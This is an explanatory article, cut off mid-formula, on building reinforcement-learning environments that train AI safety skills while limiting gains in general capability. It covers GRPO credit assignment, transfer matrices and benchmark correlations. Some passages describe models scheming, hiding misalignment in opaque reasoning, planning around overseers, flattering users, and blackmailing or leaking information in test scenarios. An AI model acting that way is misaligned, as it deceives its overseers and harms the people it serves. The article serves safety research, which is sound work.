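# Designing reinforcement learning environments for AI safety skills that add little to general capability

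## What a reinforcement learning environment trains, and what counts as spillover

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models usually train them first to predict text, then apply RL to tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer, writing a program that has to pass its tests, or making a purchase on a simulated website. An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, the tools a model may use on them, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) that gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Most environments are built to make models more capable, and there is now a market for such environments.

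Some researchers want environments that train models in skills useful for safety work, such as working out what happens inside another model or reporting confidence accurately, without making the models better at everything else. They want this limit because AI models also do a growing share of the research that produces stronger AI models. If training helps safety work and that research equally, the balance between the two stays roughly the same.

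No known study builds an environment for a safety skill, tries to limit the resulting gains in general capability, and then measures those gains. The evidence on whether this can work is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from experiments on how training in one kind of reasoning carries over to another. Most of these experiments used small open models, and the researchers usually wanted more carry-over.

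### Tasks, tools and grader

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, explains on its blog that an evaluation scores whether a model can do something, and an environment also feeds that score back as a training signal. So making a good evaluation is most of the work of building an environment. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub*, a post about a platform for sharing environments, lists an environment's contents as "data, harnesses, and scoring rules", which are other names for the tasks, tools and grader. The harness is the software through which the model acts.

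BlueDot suggests finding tasks by having a model repeat a project that an AI safety student has already finished, such as an analysis of a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), and seeing where the model gets stuck. For example, it might fail to identify what an attention head does. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Working out their functions is a standard exercise in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

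Suppose a designer builds that exercise into an environment. The task describes a two-layer transformer with eight heads in each layer. The model has to find the head that helps the network continue repeated sequences: if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just come up again, the head helps the network predict "B". The model can use a Python session and TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering a network's internal activity. In one attempt, or episode, the model might start by writing a short plan. It then feeds the network random sequences, each repeated once, and records which positions each head attends to. The code crashes because two arrays have different shapes, so the model reads the error message and fixes the bug. One head now stands out. The model switches that head off, confirms that the network can no longer predict the repeated half, and answers "second layer,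 head 5". The grader compares this with the designer's answer key and returns a reward of 1; any other answer would have earned 0. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable because an automatic check computes it.

Very little in that episode is specific to interpretability beyond knowing which sequences to feed in, what to record and which head to switch off. The planning, Python, debugging and habit of checking a result before reporting it would be useful in almost any technical job. BlueDot sensibly distinguishes general capabilities, such as Python, from safety-specific ones, such as using TransformerLens for interpretability research, but a model can't use TransformerLens without writing Python.

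### One training step, with numbers

What happens to the model after the episode depends on the training algorithm. A widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the critic. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

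$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group and std is their standard deviation.

Say the model tries the head-finding task four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that is about 0.43. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. (Some implementations divide the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes this dependence on convention. Nothing below turns on it.)

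The advantage then scales the update. A model writes its attempt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token there is some small change to the model's weights that would have made that token more probable. Leaving aside a correction for length and a cap on how far any one token's probability may move, GRPO changes the weights θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

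Here *x* is the task, *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is token number *t* of attempt *i*, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Training pushes the model towards every token of the successful attempt with strength 1.73, and away from every token of each failed attempt with strength 0.58.

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A task is therefore useful for training only while the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

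### How general skills get the credit

The simplest reason to expect spillover is that the advantage is calculated once per attempt and applied equally to every token in the response, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. The line of code that recorded where each head attended gets the same 1.73 as the plan, the bug fix and the final check. The grader checked only the answer, and nothing in the formula separates the steps that required knowledge of neural networks from the steps any competent programmer would take.

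GRPO reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two simulated environments, one of household chores and one of online shopping. They built a map of valid moves from successful attempts and labelled any action off the map "unreasonable". In the successful attempts, 41.6% of the household actions and 39.6% of the shopping actions were unreasonable. When they assigned credit step by step instead, GRPO's success rate rose by as much as 16.7 points. They were concerned with wasted training and did not measure spillover. But if GRPO rewards errors because they occur in successful attempts, it will also reward good general habits that occur there.

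Failed attempts also push the model. Suppose all four attempts open with exactly the same plan. The plan receives one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which add up to zero, so the model learns only from whatever set the success apart from the failures. If the three failed attempts crashed on the array bug and never recovered, this group mostly teaches debugging. If all four had clean code and three of them looked for the wrong pattern, it mostly teaches interpretability. This matters for design because the same task and grader can teach quite different lessons, depending on why the model fails.

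Deng and colleagues saw a version of this cancellation in practice. They took models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, applied a single GRPO update for one maths question at a time, and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. The gains tended to be weakest where the failed responses were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format, so the penalties fell on reasoning that the correct responses shared. When they set the negative advantages to zero, the gains were substantially larger. GRPO therefore pushes the probability of a successful attempt upward but does not always raise it.

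Spillover also occurs because the model uses one set of weights for every task, so a change made for one task alters its behaviour on others. This would happen even if a designer could direct the credit to the interpretability steps alone. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-order estimate of the effect. If a training step on one domain moves the weights by −η*g*, where *g* is that domain's gradient and η is the step size, then the loss on another domain with gradient *g*′ changes by about −η⟨*g*, *g*′⟩. The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the second domain improves without any training of its own, and it is zero when they are at right angles, so the second domain's loss stays about the same.

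The amount of spillover varies a good deal. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with small open models, training on questions about tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. They wanted more transfer, and built a method that favours the domains that help the others most. None of their six domains was a safety skill. Their result offers limited encouragement to designers who want less transfer, because it shows that how far gains spread depends on the training domain, which a designer may be able to choose.

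### What counts as spillover

A safety skill, such as finding flaws in another model or stating confidence accurately, is an ability people want in a model because it helps make AI systems safe. General capability is competence across many unrelated tasks, including the AI research and development that produces stronger models. Spillover is a gain in general capability that comes from training on a safety skill.

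Spillover is thus a gain, whereas developers who test a model on unrelated tasks after specialised training are normally looking for losses. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) is typical. It reports that after RL on an application-building task, the model's scores on code editing, instruction following, long documents, factual reliability and competition mathematics held steady or rose modestly, and it counts this in the method's favour. Developers working on safety training take much the same view. Anthropic set AI agents to find remedies for alignment failures such as deception, and reports that the remedies improved safety benchmarks "while preserving capability". OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a realistic RL run, aiming for broad improvement, and found that the model did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception,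 harmful advice and health. None of these developers tried to limit general gains, and a designer worried about spillover needs to detect the kind of modest rise that they would report as good news.

A score can also rise either because the model has acquired an ability or because training has got it to use one it already had, which researchers call elicitation. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, acknowledges that the distinction is often unclear, since an AI that does badly at a task may have failed to apply what it knows or may never have known how to do it. GRPO makes the distinction even less clear. Each step strengthens things the model already does some of the time, which looks like elicitation, but thousands of steps can add up to behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. The distinction matters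 for risk because, if training on interpretability only elicits better programming, anyone could perhaps have got the same improvement with a good prompt, and the environment has added less danger than the score suggests.

Differential training raises a safety skill by more than it raises general or dangerous capability. The aim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* describes as accelerating safety while slowing the more dangerous developments. Differential training aims only to accelerate safety, and people disagree about whether safety skills can be separated from general ones enough to do even that.

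### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose a designer trains a model in the head-finding environment and then evaluates it on new tasks from the same environment, problems from interpretability researchers' own work, and a broad set of unrelated tests. The scores below are invented.

| | Environment tasks | Real safety work | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 50 |
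| Only the skill improves | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Both improve, the skill by more | 60 | 50 | 53 |
| The gain stays inside the environment | 60 | 31 | 50 |

A designer who skips the middle column can't tell whether low spillover comes with a useful safety skill or a useless one. A model that has learned a quirk of the answer key, or a trick that works only on two-layer networks, will show no spillover, because it has learned nothing that applies anywhere else. Low spillover is a good result only if there is also evidence that the skill carries over to work that safety researchers need done.

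The proposals mostly aim for a result where both improve, but the safety skill improves more than general capability. BlueDot warns against inadvertently pushing general capabilities, but the same post also asks that beneficial capabilities outpace dangerous ones "by a wide margin", which is a request about relative speed. Redwood Research is more explicit in its essay on the point at which people hand most safety research over to AIs, defining the improvements it wants as differential, relative to "just increasing general capabilities". The skills it lists include messy conceptual work, anticipating safety problems and making strategic decisions where feedback is poor. Redwood would prefer to hand over to AIs only a little above the minimum capability the job requires, because weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (secretly working against their developers). Some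 spillover is tolerable on that plan, because if training improves the skill enough, developers can reach the level of safety work they need with a model that is weaker overall.

The table doesn't show how much spillover is tolerable, because twenty points on interpretability problems and three points on unrelated tests are not in the same unit, and three points could be a lot if they came from AI research tasks. Redwood's wording suggests a better comparison, with ordinary training. If ordinary training that adds three points on the unrelated tests would also add four on real safety work, an environment that adds twenty along with the same three is strongly differential. If ordinary training would also have added twenty, the designer has built a normal capabilities environment whose tasks happen to be about interpretability.

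## Choosing a safety skill that adds little to general capability

Before building tasks, a designer has to choose a skill to train, ideally one that safety research badly needs and that research on making models more capable hardly uses. But many of the skills people want most, such as good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check, look useful for both. Safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should train models in these skills.

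The advice to think about this in advance goes back at least to Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The paper is a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk (risk to humanity's long-term potential), and it recommends improving the balance between safety and capabilities. A project can achieve its safety goal and still do harm by that standard if it advances capabilities more than safety. Safety researchers call such side effects capabilities externalities, and spillover is one kind.

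### The case for training conceptual skills

Redwood Research's argument for targeted training is about the order in which AIs acquire abilities. Suppose AIs can automate AI research two years before they can do conceptual safety research as well as leading human experts. During those two years, AIs would be building stronger AIs very quickly while the hardest parts of safety research still depended on humans. Redwood wants to shorten that gap by getting AIs to the point where they can do all safety work earlier, relative to more dangerous milestones. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a related plan, says that if AIs are comparatively bad at research that is hard to verify, they may already be speeding up AI research enormously by the time they can take over safety work.

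Redwood prefers AIs that are weaker, particularly at opaque reasoning (thinking that overseers can't read), because a model that is good at it could hide serious misalignment. Waiting for a bigger model with better conceptual judgement could also mean accepting more opaque reasoning.

AI companies may not do this training themselves. A company soon finds out if its model writes code that doesn't run, but it loses few customers if the model reasons badly about a question with no known answer. Redwood therefore expects little commercial pressure for good judgement where feedback is poor, or for alignment research that doesn't also raise productivity. But it acknowledges that commercial work on other hard-to-check tasks might produce useful methods.

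The essay describes several ways to train these skills. A team could use tasks that require judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting, games that involve decisions under heavy uncertainty, or some kinds of research taste (a sense of which projects are worth pursuing). It could build RL environments that closely resemble real safety research, though people would have to do much of the scoring. It could collect large amounts of human work and feedback in the field. Or it could run experiments to find which domains transfer well to the wanted skill, then train on those at scale.

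Looking for domains that transfer well can conflict with limiting spillover. Redwood thinks it very likely that, by the time AIs are capable enough to take over safety work, different types of training will transfer substantially to one another. That would help a team improve a skill it can't score by training on one it can, but it would also make the AI better at AI research. A designer who wants to limit spillover would therefore need to find domains that improve conceptual safety work without improving AI research. This would require measuring transfer to both, while Redwood proposes measuring only transfer to conceptual safety work.

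Redwood would like to avoid bringing dangerous milestones forward, but acknowledges that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". It sets aside work that makes AIs more useful generally, because success would clearly speed up AI progress. Its proposal depends on conceptual skills being different enough from general usefulness that the benefits of targeted training outweigh the acceleration it causes.

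### The same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research

Other safety researchers doubt that safety research and general AI research require different enough skills. Current models are bad at forming accurate beliefs and knowing how far to trust them, struggle with messy conceptual questions, and are unreliable where no answer key exists. These weaknesses make them worse at both kinds of research. An AI helping a company build its next model has to decide which ideas deserve computing time, notice when an encouraging result is a fluke, and abandon an approach before there is conclusive evidence that it won't work. An AI looking for ways to detect deception needs much the same judgement.

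The critics concede that a narrow skill, such as philosophical argument, is probably worth more to safety than to AI research, but they doubt that anyone can train it without improving messy reasoning in general. They can point to experiments in which training on logic problems also made models better at mathematics. They also worry that other people could apply a successful method to different skills. They say they would change their minds if they saw examples of someone improving a narrow ability in a language model with a method that would not work for other abilities.

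One reply is that the overlap with general capability is real but not bad. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* considers the view that catastrophe is most likely to come from AI "slop" (work that looks good but is wrong) rather than from scheming. If people build a dangerous system because an AI gave them a plausible but mistaken safety argument, then AIs that reason better make everyone safer, and capabilities and alignment research have some goals in common. This is a reason to train conceptual reasoning, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to keep spillover small.

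AI research and safety research may need different amounts of the same ability. In the discussion of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI takeoff?*, one commenter argues that future AIs will do well on tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months. The commenter expects this to hold back capabilities research much more than alignment research, because many areas of alignment can progress through short tasks. If that is right, a designer could favour skills that are useful for short tasks and avoid training models to run long projects. But the claim is a forecast, and it fits some safety work better than the open-ended strategic thinking that Redwood wants.

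People also argue that a small amount of spillover hardly matters, because companies would make the same progress anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who made a version of this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He expected incidental capabilities progress from safety research to be "a small part of total progress". The essay argues in reply that competition makes a field efficient only when people with the relevant information put in the effort, so nobody can assume that someone else was about to do the same work. This reply is particularly strong against targeted training, which is justified partly by the claim that companies neglect conceptual skills. If they do, and the skills are easy to improve, an outsider who improves them may give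 companies something they would not soon have had.

The critics also doubt that lack of ability is what prevents people from handing over safety research to models. Models already flatter their users and depart from the behaviour their developers specify. A model could be excellent at conceptual research and still not be trustworthy enough to do it unsupervised. If larger models will acquire the ability anyway, the critics would rather spend the effort on making models trustworthy. Redwood agrees that a handover needs both ability and trustworthiness, and mostly treats scheming separately. It also thinks that, on the default path, somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from AIs that scheme. This only partly supports work on competence, because the first category also includes ordinary failures of alignment.

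### Whether the company stops earlier

A September 2026 discussion of early handover revealed an assumption on which much of this depends. Its argument starts with a fairly responsible company that is between one and twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company wants AIs to do a lot of conceptual work before a rival builds something dangerous. As in Redwood's plan, better conceptual reasoning would let it use a weaker model. Better reasoning would also help the model scheme, because it could reflect on its own goals and plan around its overseers. The argument's defenders expect only some of the improvement to carry over to scheming, which also depends on other abilities, such as reasoning without leaving readable traces.

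Invented numbers make the assumption easier to see. Suppose safety work needs a conceptual score of 60, and a model in ordinary training reaches that score when its general capability is 80. With targeted training, it reaches 60 when its general capability is 70, including 2 points of spillover. A company that stops training once the model has the conceptual ability it needs can now hand over safety work to a model at 70 instead of 80, so the spillover was well worth it. But a company that trains until a fixed date, and would have reached 80 by then, now reaches 82, with a model that has better judgement and slightly more of every dangerous ability.

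The training also looks worse if companies never hand over, because humans checking the AIs' work would then be the bottleneck and better conceptual reasoning would speed things up less. A commenter on the same argument suggested that an AI might not have noticed that its goals conflict with ours, because it doesn't think far enough ahead. Better conceptual reasoning could then lead it to start scheming.

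A good ratio of safety gains to capability gains may not be enough either, because some safety work can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose, following one argument, that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and do them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, so the research takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. A training method that gives safety researchers better tools but also brings dangerous AI two years closer could then do harm overall, even though it helped safety more than capabilities.

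Redwood would answer that AIs can do the slow work too. It suggests that AIs as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, and at 30 times human speed, 25 years of work would take ten months. That is still a long time for a company with a lead of a few months, but not hopeless. Other slow work, such as passing a law, persuading governments to agree on a pause, or developing hardware to verify such an agreement, would not speed up in this way because it depends partly on people and institutions that move at human speed. How much spillover is acceptable therefore depends on how much of the remaining safety work AIs could do.

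### Measuring the overlap across models

We can't tell from these arguments how far a particular skill overlaps with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks allow this practice.

They began by giving each model a single capabilities score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, and put them in a table *B* with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of the columns along which the models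 differ most. If the weights are PC<sub>1</sub>, model *i* gets

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model at the time, scored 4.85, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small one, scored −7.56.

They then compared the capabilities scores with each safety benchmark, after reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and asks only whether both measures put the models in the same order. With *n* models and no ties, it is

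$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If the safety ranking were exactly reversed, ρ would be −1.

Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the results follow.

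| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
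| MACHIAVELLI | behaves less ruthlessly in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity part of WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Many also correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. For QuALITY, that correlation was 91.6%. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

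The results in the table suggest a difference between tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, a kind of knowledge that increases with model size. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in AI agents (models that take actions through software). In several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction cautiously and insist on measuring each case, because they had seen how badly intuition can mislead. AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to reworded or misspelled text, had a correlation of 65.5%, even though such tests sound much like tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

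The negative correlation for sycophancy (−66.8%) means that the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This is an argument for training against sycophancy, since making models larger was not going to fix it. Sycophancy and capability are still related, since the correlation is about as far from zero as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the relation may have changed since.

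### Two ways to measure calibration

A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it claims 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score, and the correlation depended on how they measured calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it was 20.1% when they used root mean squared calibration error and 95.5% when they used the Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is.

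If *c* is the model's stated confidence in its answer, and *p* is how often it is right when it states that confidence, the Brier score breaks down into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Lower is better for both. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, as is a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence. The first part is therefore zero for each, but the refinement part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. The stronger model gets a much better Brier score just because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues recommend root mean squared calibration error because it is the square root of the first part alone.

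The recommendation makes sense for comparing models, but a designer should be careful with it. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a safety researcher tell which answers to doubt. To be useful, the model has to assign high confidence to its right answers and low confidence to its wrong ones, which improves the refinement part. A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones is also more able to correct the wrong ones. The low correlation may therefore arise partly because the measure leaves out this ability, which is the most useful aspect of calibration both for safety and for everything else. The designer of the grader has to find a way to reward calibration without rewarding knowledge.

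### Later checks on these correlations

No known study has repeated the whole *Safetywashing* analysis on current models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the original data and code. It found that many of the benchmarks that didn't simply track capability also had very low correlations with each other. Only the three jailbreak benchmarks were clearly correlated with each other. So safety, apart from capability, is probably not a single quality, and a designer has to consider each skill separately.

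*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check. It uses 53 models and 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. This fits the earlier results, in which the part of BBQ that gives the model enough information to answer had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Both studies suggest that a benchmark's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures.

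The closest thing to a test of reviewing skill is R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly called safe, correlated at only 0.16. But specificity doesn't isolate the safety skill, because a model that calls every record safe gets a perfect score while missing every unsafe one.

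Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable these correlations are in small groups of models. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for the first nine models they tested but later fell to 0.16. R-Judge specificity appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A designer who tests only a handful of models to see whether a skill is separate from capability could easily get either answer by chance.

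Some newer evidence supports the finding that certain kinds of bad behaviour increase with capability. Wang and colleagues put 21 models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes several other benchmarks whose developers report that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack, though it didn't verify those reports.

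### Why a correlation doesn't predict spillover

A correlation across models shows which abilities have tended to rise together as companies built bigger and better models. A designer needs to know what else changes when a given model is trained only on the chosen skill. Even a perfectly reliable correlation would not show this, because the models in these studies differ in size, data, computing power and training method all at once.

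A skill can correlate strongly with general capability even if training it does little to improve other skills. For example, bigger models probably answer questions about medieval Icelandic law more accurately than smaller ones, because they retain more of their training data. Scores on a test of Icelandic law would therefore correlate with scores on capability benchmarks. But there is little reason to think that training a model on Icelandic law would make it better at programming.

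Conversely, a skill may look separate from general capability only because nobody has worked on it yet, and may stop looking separate once somebody does. Suppose no company has trained its models to plan long investigations of another model's behaviour, so all of them score close to zero. The small differences between their scores are mostly noise, so the correlation with capability is weak. Training on those investigations could still teach a model to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, all of which it could use in AI research.

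The correlations are still useful for choosing how to measure a skill. If a test score rises whenever a model gets better at anything, a designer can't use it to show that an environment improved the safety skill specifically. The correlations also help in guessing what would happen without the training. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers focus on problems that bigger models won't solve. Redwood's argument about timing is a partial answer to this, because an ability that would arrive anyway may be worth having early, in a weaker model. To measure spillover itself, researchers have to train a model on the skill and test it on other tasks.

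### Comparing the candidates

Some proposed skills have no measured correlation with general capability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that interpretability is too broad to judge as a whole, and that it is hard to say with confidence how likely even a single technique, such as the study of circuits in transformers, is to advance capabilities. That argument is about what interpretability research might discover. An interpretability environment also trains a model to use the tools, and much of that is ordinary programming, as the head-finding task showed.

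Reviewing other models' work has helped with both safety and general capability. *Alignment and capabilities* gives debate as an example, in which AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to make AI safer, and their debates also improved image classification accuracy. An AI that is good at finding flaws in a safety argument would probably also be good at finding bugs in training code. Designers could still focus on flaws that matter mainly for safety, such as signs that a model is hiding something.

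A great advantage of forecasting is that forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Redwood wants AIs to be very good at it and hopes that practice will partly carry over to judgement on questions without answers. But the essay also suggests keeping forecasting out of training and using it to test whether a model that has never practised it really tries when asked for its best forecasts. A team that trains on forecasting loses that test, or at least has to hold back some of the material.

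In the table below, J marks a judgement that no experiment supports. Calibration and resistance to sycophancy seem the best skills to try first. Both are useful in almost any safety work and take fairly little effort to score, and there is some evidence that they don't simply rise with capability. Conceptual reasoning would be worth more if it worked, but of the six skills it has the weakest case for low spillover into general capability.

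| Skill | Use for safety | Use for AI research | Evidence on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | High: shows overseers which answers to check (J) | Moderate: helps decide which results to trust (J) | Ren and colleagues: correlation with accuracy of 20.1% or 95.5%, depending on the measure |
| Resistance to sycophancy | High: a reviewer has to be able to disagree (J) | Low to moderate: frank criticism of research plans helps (J) | Ren and colleagues: correlation of −66.8% with capability, in older models |
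| Interpretability tool use | High: helps find hidden problems in a model (J) | Low to moderate for the specialised part, high for the programming (J) | No correlation available |
| Reviewing other models' work | High: humans can't check everything (J) | High: the same skill finds bugs and weak experiments (J) | Wang and colleagues: correlation of 0.71 with MMLU by balanced accuracy, for judging agents' behaviour |
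| Forecasting | Moderate to high: practice for strategic decisions (J) | Moderate to high: predicts which experiments will pay off (J) | No correlation available; Redwood Research expects some transfer to other judgement |
| Conceptual reasoning | High: needed for the safety questions that are hardest to check (J) | High, though people dispute how high (J) | Arguments only |

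## Estimating transfer with small training runs

Before committing to a skill, a designer can train a small model on it for a few hours and then test the model on other tasks. Several groups have run such experiments with ordinary reasoning tasks. Their methods are useful for choosing a safety skill, but their results are harder to use because they conflict on which kinds of training transfer.

### How to build a transfer matrix

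A transfer matrix is a table showing how much training on each domain changes the score on every other domain. To build one, the designer trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each domain alone, keeping the settings, the number of tasks and the number of passes through them the same. The designer then tests every copy, and the original model, on all the domains. Each row represents a trained copy, each column represents a test, and each cell contains the copy's score on that test minus the original model's score.

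For a safety skill, the tests have to include AI research tasks, though no copy of the model needs to train on them. It also helps to add a row for ordinary training on maths and code, which shows what a company would have gained anyway. Another useful row is for a placebo run, which uses the same prompts, compute and answer format as the real run but a reward that carries no information about the skill. The numbers below are invented.

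| Training | Calibration | Finding flaws | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | +15 | +3 | +4 |
| Finding flaws | +4 | +18 | +11 |
| Ordinary maths and code | +2 | +6 | +12 |
| Placebo with the calibration prompts | +1 | +2 | +3 |

In the first row, calibration training added 15 points to calibration and 4 to AI research. But the placebo run also added 3 points to AI research, so learning calibration accounts for only about one of those 4 points. The other 3 are still spillover, though people could probably get them from almost any environment. Training on finding flaws looks worse because it added 11 points to AI research. It is still differential training, since ordinary training added slightly more to AI research and only a third as much to skill at finding flaws.

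Training small models takes fairly little compute. Yang and colleagues report that each mixed run in their transfer experiments used about 28 GPU-hours to go through 6,000 tasks twice. A run on one domain has a sixth as many tasks, so it should take about 5 GPU-hours, and a six-row matrix should take about as many GPU-hours as one mixed run.

Measuring small gains precisely is harder. If a model gets about half of 200 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a designer would probably miss a 3-point gain in AI research. Measuring the difference to within 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 4,800 questions, or fewer if both models tend to fail on the same ones. Training also adds noise. When Yang and colleagues repeated one method with three random seeds, its scores on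 a set of logic puzzles had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Researchers looking for transfer can tolerate this noise because the gains they want are often 10 points or more. A designer trying to show that spillover is close to zero needs more questions and more repeated runs.

### The matrix behind the Transfer-Aware Curriculum

Yang and colleagues built their matrix from six domains: maths, code generation, logic, science, questions about tables, and simulation. In simulation tasks, the model works out a program's output or input without running it. Each copy trained on 1,000 tasks for two epochs. The simulation gains given earlier, 14.6 points from training on tables and 5.0 from training on maths, come from this matrix. Maths was among the least transferable of the six domains, even though RL for reasoning uses it most.

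They wanted the matrix so they could decide what a model should train on next. Their method, the Transfer-Aware Curriculum, chooses a domain at each step and favours those that seem to help the others. Running a separate experiment before every choice would take far too much compute, so the method estimates transfer from gradients already computed during training.

### A cheaper estimate from gradients

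The estimate uses the first-order formula given earlier, which comes from a Taylor expansion. With weights θ, step size η and gradients *g* as before, the loss *L<sub>j</sub>* on domain *j* after one training step on domain *t* is

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_t) = L_j(\theta) - \eta \langle g_t, g_j \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_t^{\top} H_j\, g_t + \dots$$

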